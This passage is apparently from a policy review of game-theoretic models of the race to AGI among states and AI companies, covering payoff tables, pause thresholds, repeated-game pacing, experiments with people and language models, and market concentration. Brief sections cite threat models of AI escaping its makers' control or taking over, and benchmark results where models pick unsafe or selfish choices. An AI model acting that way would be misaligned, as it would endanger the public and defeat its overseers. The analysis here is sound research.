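(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Suppose being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and a country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a 25% chance of winning. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 75%, which is worth a quarter of 8, or 2. If the added danger does less than 2 in harm to each country, both accelerate, and they end up in more danger with the same even chance of winning. If the harm is above 2, mutual restraint also becomes stable. Believing that the winner gains a decisive advantage raises this threshold. If being first is worth 18 instead of 10, the harm has to exceed 4 before restraint can hold.

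But however large *c* is, accelerating remains the best reply to a rival who accelerates, on the assumption that one accelerating country creates all the danger and a second adds none. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that future work might change. If a second racer made a catastrophe more likely, holding back while the rival accelerates could make sense.

In Root's single-shot game, the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, even though they would grow fastest by cooperating. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of sabotage could instead deter states from racing. Root then adds "wonder weapons" (which AGI breakthroughs might produce), repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. Only the cumulative risks in his last version can make cooperation possible. In that version, as in the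 single-shot game of Abraham and colleagues, restraint is stable only if the players fear the technology. But Abraham and colleagues also model a race over many rounds, in which the economic returns along the way can be enough to make restraint stable. This happens only if AGI is very unlikely to arrive in any one round and mutual restraint brings higher returns in the meantime than a mutual race.

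### The case that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman accept the racers' main premises but argue that these are reasons not to race. If an American project could neutralise China's or Russia's nuclear deterrent, those countries would have good reason to see it as a threat to their survival, and they would have to act before it was finished. They might consider a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, by hacking or with conventional weapons, less dangerous than waiting.

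A racing state could avoid attack if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, if it kept the project secret, or if its rivals thought they could still win. The paper rejects the first possibility because the argument for racing assumes well-informed states, and it considers secrecy unlikely for a project of that size. That leaves a close contest, in which rivals have less reason to attack than if the leader were far ahead, but the leader in the 2013 model has the least room for safety precautions.

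Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that accelerating AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable.

Katzke and Futerman make a similar argument about loss of control. Only very rapid progress would give the winner a decisive advantage, and AI is hardest to control when progress is that fast. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be a mortal danger to its makers if it escaped their control. Anyone who expects a huge prize should therefore expect a huge risk too. But they take no position on how likely loss of control is, so a racer can accept their argument and still think the odds are good enough.

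Besides a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn of misuse by whoever controls the AI, preventive war, disruptions that accumulate until society breaks down, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Technical work on making AI follow human intentions would remove only the danger of a takeover. The others need laws, treaties and institutions, and a race leaves too little time to create them.

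They present their case in four payoff tables, which this table condenses. The numbers are one state's payoffs, and they intend only the order of the numbers to matter.

| Step in the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Add the dangers of a mutual race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubt that winning brings domination | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
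| Add the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The game becomes a stag hunt only in the last row, so the argument depends heavily on the claim that states that hold back will later cooperate. A critic who doubts that claim can stop at the third row, where racing never does worse than restraint.

The paper could have made a stronger case in the second row, which counts the extra dangers only when both states race. A state racing alone might also lose control of its AI. If that risk lowers the payoff from racing alone by another point, the third row becomes a stag hunt without any added benefit from cooperation. But the change also weakens the paper's case in one way, because a disaster caused by a lone racer would hurt the state that held back too, making restraint riskier for any state unsure of the other side.

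They doubt that a winner could dominate, partly because it may need to be many steps ahead. Rapid self-improvement could produce a lead that large, but it would also make the AI harder to control, and a state that loses control of its AI has no advantage to use.

### When a moratorium becomes the best choice

Roussel and colleagues try to calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to be before a state preferred to pause. Their model assumes a 15% chance of catastrophe if a state races and wins, and none if it pauses. The 15% is their judgement, based partly on surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

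Suppose two evenly matched states compete and the winner takes everything. Safe victory is worth 1, defeat 0, and a catastrophe −*C*. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. At the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty plotted in the paper, a state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning to 82%. After allowing for the 15% risk, its chance of a safe victory is about 69%, and the chance of catastrophe is 12%. Racing therefore adds 19 or 20 percentage points to its chance of safe victory and 12 to the chance of catastrophe, so pausing is better if *C* is above about 1.6.

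If the other state is already racing, however, joining in raises the chance of a safe victory from 18% to a little over 42%, while the chance of catastrophe rises only from 12% to 15%. Pausing alone makes sense only if *C* is above about 8.9, because most of the danger exists whether or not the state joins in.

The balance also changes with the size of the lead. The ranges of *C* below come from the paper's formulas, with the same level of uncertainty.

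| Leader's chance of winning if both pause | Both race | Leader pauses, follower races | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | never | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 79% | below 3.1 | never | never | above 3.1 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | never | above 3.6 |

A race is the only stable outcome over the widest range of conditions when one side is modestly ahead, rather than when the two are level. The follower has a lot to gain by cutting corners, and the leader isn't far enough ahead to hold back while it does. With a bigger lead, the leader may pause while the follower keeps racing, as American critics of a moratorium fear China would. But in the same model, both sides pause if the follower also fears a catastrophe enough, and they don't need to trust each other to do it.

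More uncertainty about the technology makes pausing easier. Doubling it lowers the thresholds for evenly matched states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then improves a state's odds by less. A smaller advantage for the winner also lowers the thresholds.

A moratorium may look better in the model than it would be in practice. In the model, a pause removes all the risk, which no real pause could guarantee, and one of the two pausing states still wins the prize safely in the end. Such a pause is closer to pacing than to the prohibition on superintelligence that campaigners have called for, and a state might accept pacing but refuse a prohibition.

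Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and President Biden's order on AI safety. The polls and letters show concern, but Trump has since rescinded the order, so the evidence about governments is mixed. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the call for a prohibition. Dung is an author of both this paper and *Against racing to AGI*, so the two are not fully independent.

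### Where the two sides disagree

All these models compare winning, losing to a rival and catastrophe. Every threshold in the moratorium model depends on the winner's advantage divided by 1 + *C*, which is the same quantity as the 2013 hostility ratio. For evenly matched states, a mutual pause can hold if the ratio is below about 0.39, and pausing alone makes sense if it is below about 0.10. Two governments could accept the same model and still choose differently because they use different values for its inputs.

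Rivals may disagree about the chance of losing control. For a government deciding whether to race, its own effect on that chance matters most, and that effect can be small even if the overall chance is alarming. A developer may even think that its participation makes everyone safer, because it trusts itself to be more careful than whoever would win in its place. This belief directly explains why someone would build a technology they fear, and none of these models includes it. But several rivals can believe this about themselves at once, and each then speeds up to keep the others from winning.

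They may also disagree about what winning is worth, and to whom. The models of states treat each country as a single player, but the people who decide have their own interests. A president may want results before the next election. A company's owners would keep much of the profit from success, while the public would suffer much of the harm from an accident, at least if it fell short of extinction. Racing can therefore be rational for a company or a politician even when it is against their country's interests.

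The hardest disagreement is over how bad a rival's victory would be. Aschenbrenner sees defeat as close to catastrophe, and on that view even a large risk of losing control of AI may not justify restraint. Someone who expects the loser to remain independent, though poorer and less influential, will see defeat as far less bad than catastrophe.

A country can address this without first persuading its rival of anything. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make the AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or restrict its pace. If those defences worked, coming second would be less dangerous, and a government would need less confidence in its rival before slowing down.

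## When will rivals slow down without being forced to?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) starts from this exchange. If both men meant what they said, their companies are in a stag hunt, and the problem is how to reach the equilibrium in which everyone pauses, given that nobody can enforce a promise.

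Companies and governments set their pace repeatedly and can respond to what their rivals did last time, which could help them slow down without being forced to. Single-shot models of a race leave this out because each side chooses only once.

### Restraint in repeated games

Suppose two sides play a prisoner's dilemma every year, with an 80% chance each time that there will be another year. Each side gets 3 if both pace themselves and 1 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 4. Both follow a rule that economists call a grim trigger: pace until the other side races, then race forever. If both keep to the rule, each gets 3 a year for an average of five years, or 15. A side that breaks it in the first year gets 4 that year and 1 a year for an average of four more years, or 8.

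With these payoffs, the threat deters cheating as long as the chance of another round is at least one in three. Slow detection makes restraint harder even in the simplest case. If a breach takes an extra round to discover, the cheat collects 4 twice, and the chance of another round must be at least 58%.

Mutual restraint breaks down when rivals know which round is the last. Nobody can punish what a rival does in that round, so both race in it. Since both will race then anyway, neither has anything to lose by racing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. For AI, a decisive strategic advantage would create such a final round, because the winner would no longer have to fear a response. This is why restraint in Abraham and colleagues' repeated race depended on AGI being unlikely to arrive in any one round.

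Repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If one rival will race every year whatever happens, the other's best reply is to race too, so both racing every year is also an equilibrium.

### Two firms and a safety level

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-maximising firms would slow down without government intervention, as Amodei had urged the industry to do that month. Their model adds a danger that both firms share.

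Each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the running total of its past speeds. A safety level, representing progress in AI safety research and in the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster can strike only while the leading firm's capability is above the safety level, and it ends both firms' profits for good. The hazard is the rate at which disasters arrive. At a constant hazard of 0.9, for example, the firms have a 41% chance of getting through one unit of time without a disaster. Only the leader's capability matters, so a follower creates no extra danger by catching up.

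One more unit of capability raises a firm's own profit at rate α, and one more unit for its rival lowers it at the smaller rate β. Each firm's profit grows at α − β if both race and at *g*(α − β) if both pace along the safety level. Racing together adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to profit growth but also brings the hazard. When the hazard is lower than this extra growth, both firms would rather race together than pace together. Pacing then can't last, because a firm that races forever gets at least the mutual-racing payoff whatever its rival does.

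A second cutoff applies to a firm whose rival will never slow down. Suppose the firm is slightly ahead and level with safety. It can avoid the danger for a while by slowing to speed *g* until the rival catches up. But it loses growth of (1 − *g*)α, and the rival won't slow down in return. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile only if the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α.

The hazard may also rise as the leader moves further beyond the safety level. For that case, Fudenberg and Koh define an effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing from the safety level equally profitable. Their theorem distinguishes three ranges, illustrated here with α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5.

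| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| From there up to (1 − *g*)α | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Pacing survives, universal racing does not |

"Only racing" means that two firms starting level with each other and with safety can't keep pacing forever. The theorem covers strategies that depend on the firms' current positions, not their earlier actions. In the last range, it rules out an equilibrium in which both firms always race, but it doesn't prove that pacing is the only equilibrium left.

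Comparing payoffs also requires a discount rate, *r*, which measures how much less the firms value later profits. The table assumes *r* = 3 and a constant hazard, and gives each firm's expected payoff as a multiple of its current rate of profit.

| Hazard | Both race | Both pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 |
| 1.5 | 0.286 | 0.400 |

### Why a firm still races at a hazard of 0.9

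At a hazard of 0.9, both firms prefer pacing, yet racing is also an equilibrium, because a leader that slows down against a rival that never will avoids 0.9 in hazard but gives up 1 in growth. If the two firms are level, each has even less reason to slow down alone, because its rival immediately takes the lead and creates the same danger by itself.

Fudenberg and Koh work through an example in which the leader is level with safety and 0.1 units ahead of its rival. If the leader races immediately, its payoff is 0.3448. If it paces until the rival catches up and the rival then keeps racing, its payoff is 0.3396. Their formulas also give a payoff of about 0.370 if the rival starts pacing once it has caught up. Waiting therefore loses the leader about 0.005 if the rival keeps racing and gains it about 0.025 if the rival paces, so the leader should wait if it thinks the chance that the rival will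 pace is more than about 17%.

A smaller lead requires even less trust, because the wait is shorter. But if the lead is above about 0.29 units, the leader in this example won't wait even for a rival that is certain to pace. The leader loses its whole lead by waiting, since the follower keeps racing until it draws level. An American government that wants both safety and a lead over China would find that loss the hardest part to accept.

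The pacing equilibrium also works only if the firms' systems aren't already too far ahead of safety. During a pause, existing systems remain dangerous until safety catches up, and profits don't grow. With a hazard of 0.9, evenly matched firms will accept a pause of at most about 0.12 time units. If safety needs longer than that to catch up, they race forever, even though they would have paced if they had started at the safety level. So the same two firms might be able to cooperate early in a race but not later.

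This result depends on the source of the danger. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger comes from developing the technology further, so firms that stop face no additional risk and can keep the profits from what they have built. A late pause is still worth a lot if new capabilities are the main danger, but much less if systems already in use are.

If firms can remember and punish past behaviour, they can try to sustain permanent pacing with a grim trigger, in which each threatens to race forever if the other races. For hazards that never exceed the upper cutoff, Fudenberg and Koh show that this works exactly when both firms prefer pacing to racing, because a threat to race can't deter firms that would rather race anyway. In the example, the minimum hazard is still 0.5.

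Cooperation between firms is not always safe. In some cases where the firms care enough about later profits, both can earn more by taking turns running the risk, with one developing while the other holds back, than by pacing. This would benefit their shareholders but expose the public to more danger than pacing would.

Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4, so a hazard of 0.9 exceeds both instead of only the lower one. A government could therefore encourage restraint by paying for safety research, without regulating anyone's speed. But if the hazard starts at zero and builds up steadily, racing remains an equilibrium when the build-up is slow enough, even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

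### Hidden progress

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees the other's capability immediately. In reality, developers use AI models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh consider a lag *L* before a new capability becomes visible and starts to affect profits and risk. With this lag, a firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can build up a lead before its rival notices and starts racing too.

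With α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5, *r* = 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, breaking the arrangement is worth

0.4167 − 0.0718*e*^(−2.4*L*)

and keeping it is worth 0.4. The first number is the value of a breach that the rival never discovers. The second term is what the rival's response takes away, and it shrinks as the lag grows. Setting the expression equal to 0.4 gives *L* ≈ 0.61. If a breach shows within about 0.61 time units, pacing can hold, and if it takes longer, cheating pays.

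The same calculation for other hazards shows how much depends on the danger.

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

The time units are illustrative, so 0.61 doesn't mean 0.61 years. If a unit were one year, the firms would discount the future at 300% a year, which is absurd. If it were ten years, they would discount at 30% a year, face a hazard of 9% a year and have about six years to notice a breach. If racing could increase a company's profit faster than in this example, the company would need to fear a larger hazard before it preferred to pace.

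The temptation to cheat is also small here, because a breach that nobody ever discovered would be worth only 4% more than pacing. A modest penalty could outweigh that gain if detection were reliable. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators such as METR inside companies to detect breaches sooner, though rival states would find this harder to accept than companies would.

Quick detection may not be enough if the firms distrust each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can't start again, and each firm suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. If trust is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

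More transparency can do harm at first. When a firm can quickly see whether its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting for the rival to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. Early stopping becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is fast enough that a firm can stop and count on its rival to follow promptly.

### Testing the assumptions

The pacing theorem covers only two firms, but there are more than two frontier developers, and one that keeps racing is enough to push the frontier past what is safe. *Racing to Ruin* extends the argument for stopping to more firms, because each one that stops knows the others will see it and stop too. This requires every firm to be rational and to see everything. Even when the hazard is above the theorem's upper cutoff, a leader facing a rival that always races slows down only until the rival catches up, and then races again. A high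 hazard therefore doesn't protect the others from a company or state that refuses to slow down.

In the model, both firms know the hazard and where the safety level is. In reality nobody knows either of these, and estimates of the danger differ widely. If one firm puts the hazard at 0.3 and the other at 0.9, the first prefers to race, and the second, knowing this, races too. So alarm in the United States wouldn't be enough to slow the race if Chinese leaders didn't share it.

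A disaster in the model ends both firms' profits, so when one firm is careful for its own sake, it also protects the other. Most accidents wouldn't ruin both firms. If a failure bankrupted only the company responsible, its rivals might gain customers, and they would have less reason to care whether it was careful. Harm to the public doesn't affect the firms' choices in the model unless it also ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took such harm into account, which is an argument for making them pay for it.

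In the model, development costs nothing and safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. Real firms would save money by slowing down, which makes slowing down more attractive than it is in the model. But if safety research depends on more capable AI models, as some advocates of speed argue, waiting for it to catch up would take longer, which makes slowing down less attractive.

### People playing the race

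Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race. They recruited participants online and paired them anonymously as the heads of two competing companies, and 340 people completed the study. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Each round also paid a few points:

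| Your choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine. The company that had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. The winner, but not the losers, then risked a setback that would wipe out all it had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that had been Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

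The next table compares some expected payoffs under these rules with what people did. The figures for a single Unsafe choice apply to a nine-round race against a rival who always chooses Safe.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe once, rival always Safe | Unsafe choices by participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

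A player can beat a careful rival with a single Unsafe choice, even when the maximum risk is 90%. But if both players keep trying to stay ahead, each player's expected score can fall from 59 points to 7.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted more Safe choices at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. People's willingness to take risks, measured with a set of gambles, didn't predict their choices either. The 10% group, which they added later, chose Unsafe significantly more often. Still, raising the maximum risk from 10% to 90% lowered the share of Unsafe choices by only eight percentage points.

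They then looked for other explanations in the data, and the best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous move. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the rival had just done so. This fits other experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which people often copy the other player's last move, and measured attitudes to risk predict little. But the result is tentative, because the link was less than half as strong and just missed statistical significance in the type of regression they had planned in advance, which allows for differences between pairs.

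The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is even weaker. In some analyses, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but the effect was barely significant in one version and not significant in another. It also appeared only after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe. The paper describes these later findings as exploratory and says they don't establish cause and effect.

After every round, the participants could see each other's previous choices, progress and accumulated risk. They had the transparency that Fudenberg and Koh recommend, but still chose Unsafe more than half the time. This doesn't refute the theory, because the setback hit only the winner, so players had no reason to fear a rival's recklessness except that it might make them lose the prize. They also couldn't talk or make promises.

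### Language models playing the race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the same game. They kept the payoffs, prize, number of rounds and three risk levels that the human players had faced.

The models differed widely. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People chose it 56% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to this, but its choices depended much less on its rival's last move. People also usually differed from one another far more than repeated runs of the same model did.

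It is doubtful that such choices are strategic. Pham and colleagues tested whether a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. When they replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the model's choices depended on which letter stood for which action. They didn't report the same test for the seven models in the main comparison, so it isn't clear how well those models understood the game.

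Instructions had a much larger effect than competition. Telling a model it was playing an executive with a high rather than low tolerance for risk raised its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Adding companies had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. These results don't properly test the theory that more rivals make a race more dangerous, because the payoffs also changed with the number of companies.

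### GT-HarmBench

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, first posted in February 2026, Cobben, Huang and colleagues tested how models handle a broader range of such conflicts. They turned a public catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios, each with the structure of a simple two-player game such as the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt or chicken. They gave both roles to the same model and counted how often its two choices produced the highest total payoff. Each game had only one round, so the models had no future dealings to consider.

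The 15 models reached the best joint outcome in 61% of cases on average. The average was 47% in the prisoner's dilemma, 57% in the stag hunt and 77% in chicken, where a clash is the worst outcome for both sides. Individual models varied widely. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the best joint outcome 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%.

Some of the models didn't seem to be responding to the incentives. A player who cares about payoffs should cooperate more readily in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma. But GPT-5.2 cooperated 31% of the time in the stag hunt and 59% in the prisoner's dilemma. Its answers may have depended more on the stories used to present the games than on the payoffs.

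The wording mattered a lot here too. When Cobben and colleagues added explicit payoffs to the stories, the share of best joint outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken fell by about 11 percentage points on average. When they gave the models only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, with no story, the models made the selfish choice 91% of the time on average.

They also tried to encourage cooperation by adding a few sentences to the prompt. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised the share of best outcomes by 31 points, while contracts raised it by only 3. In chicken, a model told that the other driver would swerve often drove straight on, and head-on crashes rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages. When a rival would gain by going ahead alone, a promise of restraint can encourage it to do so.

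### From games to boards and governments

Participants in the human experiment earned a few pounds for about 20 minutes' work, had two minutes for each decision, and would never knowingly meet their rival again. A company's board can take weeks, consult lawyers and safety staff, and talk to competitors within the limits of competition law. It also answers to investors, and its members may lose their jobs if the company falls behind. A government has voters, allies and intelligence agencies. These differences might make boards and governments more careful than the participants or less careful, so the 56% isn't an estimate of how often real developers would cut corners.

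The experiment bears more directly on the common hope that rivals will slow down voluntarily once the danger is great enough. Raising the maximum risk in the game from 60% to 90% made no measurable difference, even though the players knew the exact numbers. Boards and governments will have to act on much vaguer estimates. If they also tend to copy their rivals, as the players seemed to, one company's visible restraint might do more to slow the others than another warning about the risks. Nobody has yet tested this with experienced executives or officials, or in a race where one side's disaster ruins both.

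The games with language models are a poor guide to how people behave, but they matter if leaders ask such models for advice. In one scenario from Cobben and colleagues' collection, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or push ahead, without knowing what the rival country will do. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate. A ministry could therefore get opposite advice depending on which model it used, or perhaps on whether it described the scenario or gave only the payoffs.

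## Is the market narrowing to a few companies, and would fewer compete less?

Fudenberg and Koh's theorem about pacing covers two firms, and business spending on AI models has been concentrating in two companies. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on corporate AI spending, estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together took 86% of what businesses paid for direct access to models in 2026, up from 67% in 2025. A narrower market might achieve some of the restraint that agreements have not, but only if it stays narrow and the remaining developers race less than a larger group would.

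### Why a large market may hold few firms

A developer pays to train a model before the model has any customers, and can then serve each customer at low cost. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, call this a classic case of economies of scale. The same model can also edit text, check code and give health advice, so a developer can spread the cost of training over many industries.

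A textbook calculation shows how few firms such a market can support. Suppose customers spend a fixed amount *R* a year, and *n* equal firms decide how much to supply, knowing that more supply lowers the price. In equilibrium, each firm sells *R*/*n* and keeps 1/*n* of that after the cost of serving its customers, which leaves *R*/*n*². New firms enter as long as this covers *F*, the fixed cost of staying competitive. Entry therefore stops at about

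*n* = √(*R*/*F*).

If customers spend $160 billion and each firm's fixed cost is $10 billion, the market has room for four firms. Each sells $40 billion, keeps a quarter of it and just covers its fixed cost. A fifth entrant would leave every firm with $6.4 billion, too little to cover that cost. If the market then grows fourfold, the number of firms it has room for only doubles, to eight.

Real figures give a similar result. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, or about $18 billion a year at that rate. Menlo Ventures puts annual business spending on using AI at $177 billion. With these figures, the formula would leave room for about three firms if Anthropic's whole bill were a fixed cost, or about four if only half of it were. This estimate is crude because the bill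 includes the cost of serving customers but not salaries, and the market figure covers much more than models but leaves out consumers.

In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton explained why growth might not add any firms. In some industries, a firm can win customers by spending more on quality or advertising. A bigger market makes that spending more worthwhile, so the leaders increase it and any entrant has to match them. If the $160 billion market grows fourfold and the cost of a competitive model does too, there is still room for only four firms. Sutton compared food and drink industries in six countries and found that industries that advertised heavily could stay concentrated even in large markets.

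Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier models roughly tripled every year for 15 years. They were unsure whether these costs or the expected profits would grow faster. Menlo Ventures estimates that the market grew 5.4-fold in the year to September 2026, while Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was 3.8 times what it had been a year earlier. By the simple formula, the market's faster growth should have left room for more firms, yet the top two gained 19 percentage points of the market for direct access. Sutton's explanation fits this better, because many customers pay for quality. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 69.5% of the AI spending tracked by the payments company Ramp in October went to the most capable OpenAI and Anthropic models. But new competitors take time to build, so one year of growth may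 not have shown its full effect.

### Scarce inputs and feedback

An entrant with enough money still has to find chips, electricity and people. A new American power plant waits about five years to connect to the grid, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint on the AI supply chain (Akimitsu 2026). Korinek and Vipra write that researchers prefer employers with plenty of computing power and talented colleagues, so a newcomer often has to pay them extra to leave a market leader.

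User data could also favour the leader if more users produce more data, which improves the model and attracts more users. In a simulation in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), the strength of this loop determines whether several competing firms survive or one takes the whole market. Korinek and Vipra doubt that the loop is very strong for AI models, because user data isn't the main source of improvement. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that if extra data soon becomes less useful, a firm that is behind can gain more from it than the leader.

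They worry more about AI that speeds up its developer's own research, which METR found Anthropic's models already do. The firm with the best internal model might then keep increasing its lead unless further improvements became much harder to find.

### What keeps the market open

So far, rivals have been able to catch up with the leading AI developers. OpenAI's models, including those sold through Microsoft, took 69% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, according to figures in Korinek and Vipra's paper. Less than a year later, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking. One of them, Elon Musk's xAI, reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

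Customers can also easily buy from several developers. In October 2026, 44.8% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Only 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% must have paid both, which is half of the paying customers. In an earlier survey of 100 large companies, 81% used three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year before, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*. A company that has contracts with several developers can quickly move its work between them.

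Customers can also switch to open-weight models, and copying a leading model costs much less than developing one. Menlo Ventures estimates that open models' share of business usage rose from 11% to 19% in a year. They still accounted for only 4% of spending, so they affect the leading companies more by limiting prices than by taking revenue.

Prices are falling quickly too. Kharazian found that the average price of a million tokens fell by 21% in one month. This partly reflects competition, but it can also increase concentration later, because fewer firms can recover the cost of training when margins are lower. Unlike independent developers, large technology companies can cover such losses from their other businesses for years.

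### Who has the market now?

Estimates of market share differ so much that they don't even agree on the leader.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business spending on direct access to models, 2026 (Menlo Ventures) | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| Share of model spending that 100 large companies expected for 2026 (The Decoder) | 18% | 53% | 18% |
| Businesses paying the developer, October 2026 (Kharazian) | 44.8% | 40.6% | not given |
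| Main platform for building AI agents, August 2026 (Marshall) | 11% | 33% | 24% |

The last row comes from Marshall (2026), *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, and covers only 162 businesses. Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, and Andreessen Horowitz, which ran the survey in the second row, is an investor in OpenAI. Each firm's figures rank the company it invested in first. Timing may explain part of the difference, because the Andreessen Horowitz survey dates from early 2026, and The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* reports that Anthropic first passed OpenAI in Ramp's data in April.

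Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. American authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. The market shares Menlo Ventures reports give a score of at least 2,770 for 2025 and at least 4,067 for 2026. The 2026 score is roughly what two or three equal firms would produce.

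Akimitsu instead calculates an index of only about 1,150 for models, which is what a market of nearly nine equal-sized firms would have. He uses data from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers switch easily between hundreds of models. The largest provider there handled 19% of usage in July 2026, and Chinese models handled about two-thirds. But OpenRouter attracts people who want to switch, and a cheap model can process a lot of text for little money. Customer spending is probably a better guide to which companies can stay at the frontier, because it pays for the next round of training.

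SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, could make this market less concentrated. The share of Ramp's businesses that paid it rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October, and Kharazian expects a three-way race.

### The suppliers

The industries that supply model developers are mostly more concentrated than the model market, whichever measure of that market is right. Akimitsu's figures, as of July 2026, show how much more.

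| Layer | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Models, by usage | 19% (largest provider) | 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three) | 1,410 |
| Software for designing chips | 74% (top three) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 |
| AI accelerator chips | 86% (one firm) | at least 7,396 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |

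Akimitsu gives no index for accelerators, but an 86% share alone produces a score of 7,396. Taiwan also makes 92% of the most advanced logic chips.

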